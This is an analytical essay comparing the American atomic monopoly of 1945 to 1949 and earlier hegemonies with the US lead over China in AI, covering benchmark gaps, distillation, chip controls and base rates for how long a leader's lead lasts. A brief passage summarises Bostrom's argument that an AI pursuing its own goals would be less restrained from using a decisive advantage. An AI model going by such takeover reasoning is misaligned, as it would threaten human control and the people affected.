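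Ding thinks his theory favours the United States in AI, too. He told The Wire China that political leaders are fixating on the wrong things in the AI race, and that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. If he is right, a country could build the best model every year and still lose to one that used slightly older models in more of its firms. However, the theory covers economic leadership and its mechanism takes decades, so it applies much less to a technology that gives its first owner a military advantage as soon as it works.

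## The American monopoly of the atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. For the 49 months in between, only the United States had the most destructive weapon ever made, and it also had the strongest economy in the world. No state has come closer to a decisive strategic advantage. Yet the United States did not use its monopoly to rule the world, or even to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

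### Waiting for the Soviet bomb

American intelligence expected the monopoly to last about twice as long as it did. In October 1946 analysts predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the forecast became more precise but less accurate with further work. By July 1948 the analysts, now at the CIA, gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated this on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, and, according to Burr's (2009) collection of declassified documents, on 20 September, three weeks after it. An American aircraft had already picked up radioactive dust over the Pacific, but the analysts had little contact with the scientists studying it.

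The analysts had based the forecast on the Soviet Union's access to uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, an Anglo-American trust took control of sources abroad, and from 1946 Western governments restricted exports of processing equipment. The Soviet Union had to use ore with as little as 1 or 2 per cent uranium, so the analysts thought it could run no more than a small pilot reactor.

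There was good evidence against this forecast. An informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was sending the Soviet Union about 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was in making uranium metal, and it was enough for up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts worked this out, but decided that the Soviets did not have enough ore and kept their forecast. Their figures for Soviet ore came from pre-war geological surveys, and by 1946 the Soviets were already mining other deposits in the Urals.

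Steury also blames the analysts' habit of using the American project's timetable to estimate Soviet progress. The Soviets had help that the Americans had lacked, including published information, German scientists and spies. They also knew that a bomb would work, which may be the one advantage that every follower has automatically.

Burr, citing the historian David Holloway, estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without spies, the monopoly might have lasted five or six years, well short of the eight that the analysts thought most likely. Most of the analysts' error came from underestimating what the Soviet Union could do on its own.

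### Few bombs and few aircraft

In September 1945, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the American air force asked for at least 123 atomic bombs and ideally 466. The United States had enough material for one or two. The official stockpile count, in the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993), did not pass 123 until 1949. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, but still a very small arsenal until 1948.

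| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

Only specially altered B-29 bombers could carry the atomic bomb. The air force had 23 of them at the end of 1946 and 35 in 1948. The alterations cost only $32,500 per aircraft, but they were so secret that mechanics could wait six months for permission to work on them. The bomb did not fit in a new bomber, the B-45, because the plane's makers did not know the bomb's size. Secrecy hindered the American air force more than it hindered the Soviet Union, whose spies had obtained the bomb's design.

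The B-29 also lacked the range to attack the Soviet Union from the United States and return, so it needed bases abroad. In 1946 neither Britain nor France wanted atomic bombers on its soil. Most other American forces had gone home. By the end of 1946 the air force had two groups ready for combat, down from 218 at the end of the war.

In 1949 a committee of senior officers estimated the effect of a plan to attack 70 Soviet target areas with atomic bombs in about thirty days. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, by Harmon, Rice and colleagues, assumed that every bomb would reach its target. The committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity, which the Soviets could partly repair. It did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. It thought that most Soviet people would want to fight harder, and that the Soviet army could still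 advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East, though fuel shortages would slow it later.

The officers still wanted as many bombs as possible, and they thought using them early would save many Allied lives. But they expected a long war to follow. By their account, the United States did not have a decisive advantage in 1949, despite its monopoly. Western Europe was in effect a Soviet hostage, and the Americans could not protect it by bombing Soviet cities.

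The American military lead was greater after the monopoly ended. According to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of usable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The Americans had 841 in 1952. As with Slater's cotton mill, years passed between the first working copy and large-scale production.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up the monopoly. A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company, doubted that inspectors could police national atomic programmes. According to a history from Y-12, the uranium plant in Tennessee, they proposed an international authority that would own all fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs.

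Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the idea to the United Nations. Baruch added automatic punishment for violations, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Under the plan, the United States would destroy its bombs only after the authority could ensure that no other country was able to build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

The Soviets saw this as giving up their own project while the Americans kept both their bombs and the knowledge of how to make more. They wanted a ban on the bomb first, and they would not give up the veto. On 31 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan, with the Soviet Union abstaining. The Department of Energy's *International Control* treats the plan as dead by early 1947.

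A more generous offer than the Baruch Plan would probably have failed as well. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the Soviet negotiator Andrei Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, because Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was speaking from memory decades after the events, but his account agrees with what both governments did. The National Security Council's 1948 draft *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare* rejected any limit on using the bomb until an enforceable agreement was in place.

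The Americans were trying to exchange a temporary lead for a permanent arrangement, and the Soviets had little reason to accept because they expected to have their own bomb within a few years. Any rival that expected to catch up in AI might likewise refuse a leader's offer to share control.

### Preventive war

The other way to make the monopoly permanent was to attack, or threaten to attack, before the Soviets had a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell considered this in a letter of September 1945. He wrote that the world could be saved only if the United States were to fight Russia within two years and "establish a world empire by means of the atomic bomb", but that he would not dream of advocating this.

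In public Russell argued for something milder, that the West should go to war only if the Soviets refused international control. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes this from calling for war outright. Until 1947 Russell thought the Soviets would probably give in, but in May 1948 he wrote to Walter Marseille, an American correspondent, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war," though he hoped he was wrong. Perkins finds no other statement by Russell, public or private, that goes so far.

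Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, also holds that Russell wanted a threat that would prevent war. Russell described his position less carefully in 1959, when a BBC interviewer asked whether he had advocated preventive war against the Soviet Union. He replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (quoted in The Spectator (1996)).

The distinction matters more for judging Russell than for judging whether the policy would have worked. As he said in the same interview, "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called." He was counting on the West winning a short war, but in 1949 American officers thought the bombs would not end a war. If Stalin's generals had reached the same conclusion, a threat would have been weaker than Russell supposed.

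Perkins writes that the Pentagon had secret plans for a surprise attack, and names one of them, Trojan. Harmon's committee evaluated Trojan, and its report describes the plan as a response to Soviet aggression. In any case, a plan to bomb Soviet cities is poor evidence that a government intends to start a war.

George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) examines why the United States used neither threats nor war to keep its monopoly, and Blackwell's review remarks on how many hypotheses it considers. Conscience is one likely reason. The Spectator (1947) argued that a monopoly would frighten others only if they believed its owner would use it, and that a peaceful power would have scruples. Mistaken forecasts probably mattered too, since officials who expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 had no reason to hurry in 1948. The Soviets had already tested a bomb when Time's *Background For War* (1950)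 summarised the case for preventive war, which was that American superiority would never be greater.

Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that the United States may have had a decisive advantage in this period, or could have gained one by building bombs as fast as possible and destroying every rival programme. He lists reasons why people might not use such an advantage: their ambitions have limits, they follow rules, they are unsure of success, they have trouble acting together, and conquest is costly. He expects these reasons to restrain an AI pursuing its own goals much less. A government that used AI as a tool would still consist of people, so most of the restraints would remain, but better machines might well remove the doubts about success and much of the cost.

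### Bostrom's table of technology races

Bostrom uses six strategic technologies, including the atomic bomb, to estimate how far ahead a leader tends to be. His table gives the years in which the main military powers acquired each technology, and the first two were always the United States and the Soviet Union. The table below gives the lags in months for the same technologies, calculated from the dates of first tests and launches and, for multiple warheads, of entry into service.

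| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission (atomic) bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
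| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | under 1 month |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | about 60 months |

Bostrom infers that a front-runner typically leads by between a few months and a few years. He expects better surveillance and closer contact between countries to shorten this lead but not eliminate it, because one team may have better people or better luck, and a rival that has chosen a worse method may need many months to switch, even if it can see what the leader is doing.

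He then compares the lead with the length of what he calls the takeoff, the climb from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable. If the takeoff lasted days or weeks, a leader a few months ahead would almost certainly finish before anyone else had started. If it lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. If it lasted months or a few years, either outcome would be possible.

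The range is reasonable, but the table is weak evidence for it. All six lags are between the same two countries, over thirty years when both spent enormous sums on these technologies. The cases are not independent, because the rocket that gave the Soviet Union the first intercontinental missile also launched its first satellite and its first cosmonaut. The table may also leave out technologies that had no close second, which would make leads look shorter than they usually are.

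The length of a lag also depends heavily on how it is defined. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reports that Americans were shocked when the Soviets tested a thermonuclear weapon only nine months after the United States did. But the Soviet device of 1953 got most of its power from fission, and the Soviets did not test a two-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955, which makes the lag about three years. For missiles, the two countries are almost level if the lag is measured from entry into service instead of the first test.

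### Bombs, uranium and chips

AI is now often compared to the bomb. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that, if so, a race to build it is extremely dangerous, because states that put survival first would have reason to fight a great-power war over it. They think each side would prefer to cooperate if it could trust the other, which is the same problem Gromyko described in his remark about Stalin and Truman.

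The Soviets could do little to stop the American programme in 1945. China, which now trails the United States in AI, has nuclear weapons that can reach American cities, so it could threaten the United States if the American lead seemed about to become permanent. This makes an AI monopoly harder to complete than an atomic one, unless the AI itself could disable those weapons.

A leader in AI may also be able to use its systems to build better ones, whereas owning an atomic bomb did not help anyone design the next. The four-year gap between the first American and Soviet bombs is therefore no guide to how long an AI lead would last if the leader could extend it in this way.

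Both technologies, though, need something scarce that the leader can try to withhold. A bomb needs fissile material, and a frontier AI model needs many advanced chips. The attempt to corner uranium handicapped the Soviets, but they found and mined poorer ore at home. Chips are probably easier to withhold, because the machines that make the most advanced ones come from a single Dutch company and no country can mine a substitute.

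Theft would help a follower more in AI than it did with the bomb. After its spies stole the design, the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, and it had to repeat much of this work for each additional bomb. Someone who stole a trained AI model would need only the chips and electricity to run it.

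## The American lead in AI, 2023 to 2026

Chinese AI developers have usually matched a leading American model in well under a year, whereas the Soviet Union took 49 months to match the first American atomic bomb. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and the best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The average is based on an index of scores on many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models.

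Governments also measure the gap. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring (CAISI, 2026) and published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 public and private benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer estimates for particular skills.

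Some estimates of the American lead are percentages, including one from Stanford University's AI Index, one from Bloomberg Intelligence reported in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and one in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily.

Most of the estimates that give the lead in months compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this gap is close to the gap between the two countries.

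| Date | Source | What trails | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models since 2023 | 3 months |
| December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| 2026 | Stanford AI Index | Chinese models, on a public ranking | 2.7% |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public ones |
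| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight models, on hacking | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | ChinaTechNews | Chinese models | 6% |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, on reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | China Daily | Chinese models | about 3% |
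| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, on hacking | 6–7 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

The percentages are the least informative. Stanford's comes from a ranking in which people vote between pairs of answers. The ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage gap between them means little. With top ratings of around 1,500, a lead of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and a model 40 points ahead wins about 56 votes in 100. Voters may also like two models' answers equally even if only one of the models could finish a day's programming work.

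CAISI uses a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then finds the American model closest in ability to the Chinese one. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. V4 Pro scored 800 points on CAISI's scale, and GPT-5.5, released one day before it, scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so on a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance.

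By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two Claude models from April and May 2026, while CAISI found it similar to a model from December 2025. CAISI works for one of the competing governments, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, and the British figures are fairly close to its own.

Part of the difference comes from private tests. On GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 91 per cent. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61. Developers may train their models to do well on public tests, which would explain why the gap was wider on the private one. Some public tests have also become too easy to separate strong models. A hard public test can still show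 a large gap. On ExploitBench, a public test of hacking, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 38.

Converting scores into months causes more disagreement. Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model on each day and finds the most recent date when the leading model was no better. For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI counted the two models as level if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of random re-samplings of the test data. If it had required a strictly higher score, its estimate would have been six months instead of four. The average gap was 8 points on its index. Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. At that rate, 8 points is almost seven months of progress.

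China's lag behind American models can shrink while the gap in capability grows. In May 2024 a Chinese model caught up with GPT-4 after fourteen months, the longest lag in Epoch AI's series. But American models had barely improved in that time, and the best of them was only three or four points ahead of the Chinese model. In late April 2026 the lag was about five months, and the gap was nearly eleven points.

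The Chinese developer Moonshot narrowed both gaps in July 2026 with Kimi K3. On Epoch AI's scores, K3 was about five points, or a little over four months, behind the leader. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had published. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind on hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the strongest American models completed 28.5.

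As of autumn 2026, Chinese models appear to trail American ones by six to eight months on demanding work and by four or five months on most public tests.

### Is the gap closing?

DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) described China as having narrowed its gap with the United States from up to five years to a few months. It is harder to establish whether the American lead has grown or shrunk since 2023.

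*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the period since 2022 into three eras: early chatbots, reasoning models, and agents that carry out long tasks. It measures how long open-weight developers took to match the first leading model of each era. They took 8.5 months for reasoning models and between 4.8 and 6 months for agents, and the paper concludes that the time halves with every era. However, the drop from reasoning models to agents is less than half, and by the time anyone matches the first model of an era, the leader has released better ones.

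AISI also found that the gap had narrowed in hacking, where open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind for most of 2025. On Epoch AI's index, the gap grew slightly, from three months to four. According to the LessWrong post, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts open models 6 to 18 months behind throughout. The evidence fits a roughly steady lag better than a shrinking one.

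### How capability spreads

Followers can avoid repeating much of the leader's work. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, its rivals can immediately study them and build on them. According to *High stakes for nations in the great AI race*, American companies learn each other's methods by hiring each other's staff, so knowledge spreads slowly and expensively. China's more open developers learn from one another faster.

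Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether followers can make up for a lack of computing power by borrowing from the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Published results help the followers. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Knowing that something can be done also helps, as it did with the Soviet atomic bomb. But a follower still has to work out which details matter and then train its own model, which may take three months, while the leader keeps improving.

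Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, as Samuel Slater did. But they move in both directions, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish everything.

Followers probably gain most from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. About 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses in an essay that distillation cuts the computing a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold. Much of a model's reasoning ability still comes from its own trial and error, and small models learn less from distillation.

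Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that distillation shortens the expensive last step from a strong model to one near the frontier, and that enforcement will slow distillation but not end it. A leader can prevent distillation only by keeping its best models to itself, and then it cannot sell them.

Stealing a model's parameters would save a follower far more, but the criminal cases so far have involved less valuable information. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working for firms in China.

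### Chips and computing power

In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of much of the equipment for making them. The rules thus covered the means of production, which Britain's old export ban had not done when it left out the tools for making machines. The American chipmaker Nvidia then designed the H800, a weaker chip that fell just within the limits, and Washington banned it in October 2023. DeepSeek nevertheless trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 H800s. A sales ban doesn't affect chips already delivered, so it takes years to have its full effect. Chinese firms can also smuggle chips or rent them abroad through cloud services.

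Chinese developers remain short of computing power. Epoch AI guesses that their roughly tenfold disadvantage has not changed much, and that this is why the gap in capability has not changed much either. The gap in the computing used to train the largest models has grown, though not dramatically, and Epoch AI has too little data on developers' total budgets to be sure.

The Chinese lag is shorter than it would be if computing power decided everything. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing used to train frontier models grows four- or fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach the leader's present level 17 to 20 months later. The measured lag is less than half as long, and the difference is a rough estimate of what followers gain from copying and from more efficient methods of their own.

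*Keeping up with the GPTs* predicts that the American lead will shrink little over the next two or three years, because American firms are building data centres with millions of chips while export controls and weak domestic production hold Chinese firms back. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has suggested that the gap may already be widening. In late November 2026, Ahmed warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the controls and a crackdown on distillation could cause Chinese models to fall up to nine months behind.

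Critics who say bans create foreign suppliers also have some evidence. Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Chinese developers have stayed within a year of the frontier despite the controls, which have probably helped to keep them from reaching it.

### The lead among American firms

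The United States held first place on Epoch AI's scores from March 2023 to June 2026, but the leading firm changed nine times, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI led for about 86 per cent of that time, and until June 2026 neither of the others had kept the lead for more than twelve weeks. Some of the margins were tiny. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead that June by less than one point, a gap that Epoch AI treats as a tie when it compares countries.

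So almost no time separated the first two firms, but the others were well behind. In mid-August 2026 Google's best-scoring model stood where the leaders had been in early March, more than five months before. It scored almost exactly the same as Moonshot's Kimi K3, and the best models from Meta and Elon Musk's xAI scored slightly lower. At that moment OpenAI and Anthropic were about as far ahead of the rest of American industry as they were of China. (Google has since released a new generation of models.)

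Cloutier and colleagues find that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new model every 51 days on average in the latest era, compared with every 213 days in the first. Any lead one has over the other lasts only until the next release or two.

These rankings all leave out models that developers have not released. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, 218 days before the public could use it. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but did not sell a model of the same class, Fable 5, to everyone until June. If training ended in mid-February, the delay before public release was 114 days. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, while GPT-5.5, the best generally available model in CAISI's comparison, scored 41 per cent.

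A leading firm's unreleased models may therefore be four to seven months ahead of its released ones. Those months cannot simply be added to the measured gap, because Chinese firms also have unreleased models, though they may spend less time on safety testing. The hidden part of the lead matters most for judging whether it is decisive, because a firm or government could use a model against its rivals without selling it first, and followers cannot distil a model they cannot query.

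### Why firms use models that trail

In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models took the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The phone maker Xiaomi released its first model in 2025 and within a year had almost a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic. The American company Airbnb uses a model from the Chinese firm Alibaba.

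OpenRouter attracts people who shop around, so it is a poor guide to the whole market. Most Claude customers, for instance, buy it elsewhere. In 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek still trailed American developers in adoption but was helping to drive a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models worldwide.

Price is one reason for the rise. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was about as capable, cost 28 cents. Firms can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, adapt it to their work and keep their data private, and no supplier can withdraw it. Axios points out that most corporate work does not need the most capable model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing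 share of repetitive, automated tasks.

A model six months behind can also do some dangerous work. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

Most of the revenue has gone to the leading companies. The Chinese developer Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, while Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026. Wallerstein's test of hegemony is whether a country's firms win business inside rival countries. Chinese developers have begun to do this in the United States, but by giving away most of their products.

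*Two Loops* (2026), written for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that China's open models strengthen its dominance in industry. Jeffrey Ding's theory, in which the country that adopts a technology most widely pulls ahead, supports this, since cheap models should spread faster through Chinese factories and offices. But anyone can download the models, and when American companies use them, the United States gets the productivity gains.

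## What the cases share, and whether they yield a base rate

Rivals wanted what each earlier leader had, and in nearly every case they obtained some of it. The table uses Wallerstein's dates for the three hegemonies.

| Lead | What it rested on | How long it lasted | How it leaked | What ended it | What the leader kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic | Cheap ships, Baltic trade, cheap credit | 12 to 47 years | Rivals hired shipwrights and bought ships | Tariffs and wars with larger neighbours | Finance, for about a century |
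| East India companies | Charters, permanent capital, private armies | Over a century each | Very little copying | Debt, then their own governments | Nothing |
| Britain | Cotton, coal, the navy, an open market | 33 to 58 years | Emigrant workers, smuggled machines, exported machine tools | Larger industrial rivals, then war debts | Finance and the largest navy, for about a generation |
| United States | Undamaged industry, gold, the dollar | 22 to 28 years | Allies rebuilt, and American firms invested abroad | Foreign competition, Vietnam, the loss of gold | The dollar's role and the largest military budget |
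| Atomic bomb | Uranium, money, scientists | 49 months | Spies, published information, proof that a bomb would work | The Soviet test | A much larger arsenal, for years |
| American AI | Chips, money, researchers | Since 2023, with China about seven months behind | Published methods, open-weight models, distillation | Not over | Most of the revenue so far |

Leaders tried to stop the leaks with emigration laws, secrecy, an attempt to corner the uranium supply and now chip controls, but at best they slowed their rivals. Copying alone rarely ended a lead. Dutch yards were still the best in Europe when the Republic lost its position, and the English company overtook the Dutch one in a different business. The Dutch Republic and Britain both lost to countries with more people and resources, once those countries had learned enough of the leader's methods to use their size. The atomic monopoly was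 different because a single Soviet bomb ended it.

The hegemonic states all kept something valuable after their peak, usually their banks or armed forces, while the companies kept nothing because their governments could take what they had. A leading AI company's government could do the same as long as it is stronger than the company.

The lengths of the six leads vary so much that their average would be meaningless. The three hegemonies are at least the same kind of thing, so they are the place to look for a base rate.

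### An average from three hegemonies

Wallerstein's 1983 dates give hegemonies of 47, 58 and 22 years, an average of 42. Forecasting from this average requires an assumption about how hegemonies end. The simplest assumption is that they end at a constant yearly rate, so that a hegemon in its fiftieth year is as likely to fall in the next twelve months as one in its first. Three endings in a total of 127 years suggest a rate of about 2.4 per cent a year.

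Three cases can easily mislead. Perhaps hegemonies usually last much longer and these three were unlucky, or perhaps they usually end sooner. Statisticians deal with this by asking which true averages would make the record very surprising. If the true average were 18 years, three hegemonies would add up to 127 years or more only about one time in forty. If it were 205 years, they would add up to 127 years or less equally rarely. Any average between those two fits the record tolerably well, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 18 to 205 years. (The exact limits are 254, twice the total, divided by 14.45 and by 1.24. Those two numbers cut off the top and bottom 2.5 per cent of a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom.)

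This range is too wide to be very useful. If hegemonies last 42 years on average, the next one would have about a 9 per cent chance of lasting a century. If the average is 18 years, the chance is well under 1 per cent, and if it is 205 years, the chance is 61 per cent.

The American case makes a base rate even harder to establish, because the figure of 22 years assumes that American hegemony ended in 1967. Bousquet, a member of Wallerstein's own research group, thought around 1980 that American decline had not yet begun, according to *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*. In 2023 the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth still argued that the United States stood far above every other country. A reply from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, called a world with one dominant power "an artifact of the past".

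If American hegemony is still going in 2026, it has lasted 81 years so far. Leaving it out would waste information, and treating 81 years as its full length would understate how long it lasts. The standard solution is to count its years but not an ending, which gives two endings in 186 years, or one every 93 years. That is more than double the estimate that treats American hegemony as over, and the interval now runs from about 26 years to nearly 770.

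The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, though data on much earlier states give it some support. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reports that a researcher named Arbesman found this pattern in the lifetimes of 41 empires, which lasted 220 years on average. But Resilience describes a later study with more data, which found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first two centuries and then stayed high. Wallerstein's explanation also implies ageing, since a hegemon's costs rise while its rivals learn. If hegemons age, an 81-year-old one is more likely to fall than a new one, and the calculation overstates how long it has left.

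### The chance that the next one is permanent

None of the three hegemonies became permanent, but three cases cannot show that the chance of permanence is zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such problems. It starts by treating every chance from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then estimates the chance as the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of cases plus two. With no successes in three cases, the estimate is 1 in 5. In effect, the rule adds two imaginary hegemonies, one that became permanent and one that did not.

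A later rule, by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives more initial weight to chances close to 0 or 100 per cent. It adds only half an imaginary success and half a failure, which gives 0.5 divided by 4, or 1 in 8. If American hegemony is unfinished, it does not yet count as a failure, and the earlier rule gives 1 in 4 and Jeffreys's rule 1 in 6.

These figures come mostly from the starting assumptions. With no cases at all, both rules put the chance of permanence at one half, which few people would accept as a first guess about permanent hegemony. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 will hardly change their estimate after three failures. The record therefore rules out confidence that the next hegemony will be permanent, but it cannot distinguish a 10 per cent chance from a 0.1 per cent chance.

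### Other lists, other averages

Wallerstein's list is one of several. George Modelski began his with Portugal, counted Britain twice and dated his cycles by five "global wars", which ended in 1517, 1609, 1713, 1815 and 1945. Modelski's wars were contests for control of the oceans, while Wallerstein's were fought mainly on land, so the two disagree most about the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48, which falls in the middle of Modelski's Dutch cycle.

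Angus Maddison ignored wars, ranked countries by output per hour worked, and found three leaders since 1700. Dutch output per hour, in 1970 dollars, fell from 35 cents in 1700 to 33 cents in 1785, when Britain's was 32 cents and rising. Britain's reached $1.00 by 1890, when the United States was at $1.06.

Boswell's *Hegemony and Bifurcation Points in World History* (1995) combines several of these approaches, and its estimates of how long hegemony lasts vary widely. The abstract gives about 100 years for each hegemon and the text gives about 50, while the periods of mature hegemony in the paper's table average 29 years.

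The averages below come from the dates these writers give. The last column counts the American period as unfinished in 2026, as in the calculation above.

| List and what it measures | Completed periods, in years | Average | Average if the American period is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopkins and Wallerstein 1979, mature hegemony | 30, 23, 22 | 25 | 67 |
| Modelski and Thompson, peak of naval leadership | 24, 26, 25, 33, 29 | 27 | 47 |
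| Wallerstein 1983, hegemony | 47, 58, 22 | 42 | 93 |
| Boswell 1995, from victory to decline | 46, 58, 56 | 53 | 106 |
| Modelski, from one global war to the next | 62, 79, 79, 99 | 80 | 100 |
| Maddison, highest output per hour since 1700 | 85, 105 | 95 | 163 |
| Goldstein, from one settlement to the next | 167, 130 | 149 | 189 |

Estimates of how long a leader lasts on average run from 25 years to 189. The shortest average implies that a new leader has about a 14 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, and the longest implies about 77 per cent. Much of this spread would remain even if historians agreed on the facts, because they measure different things. A navy may have more than half of the world's warships for only a few years, while a country may have the most productive workers for a century.

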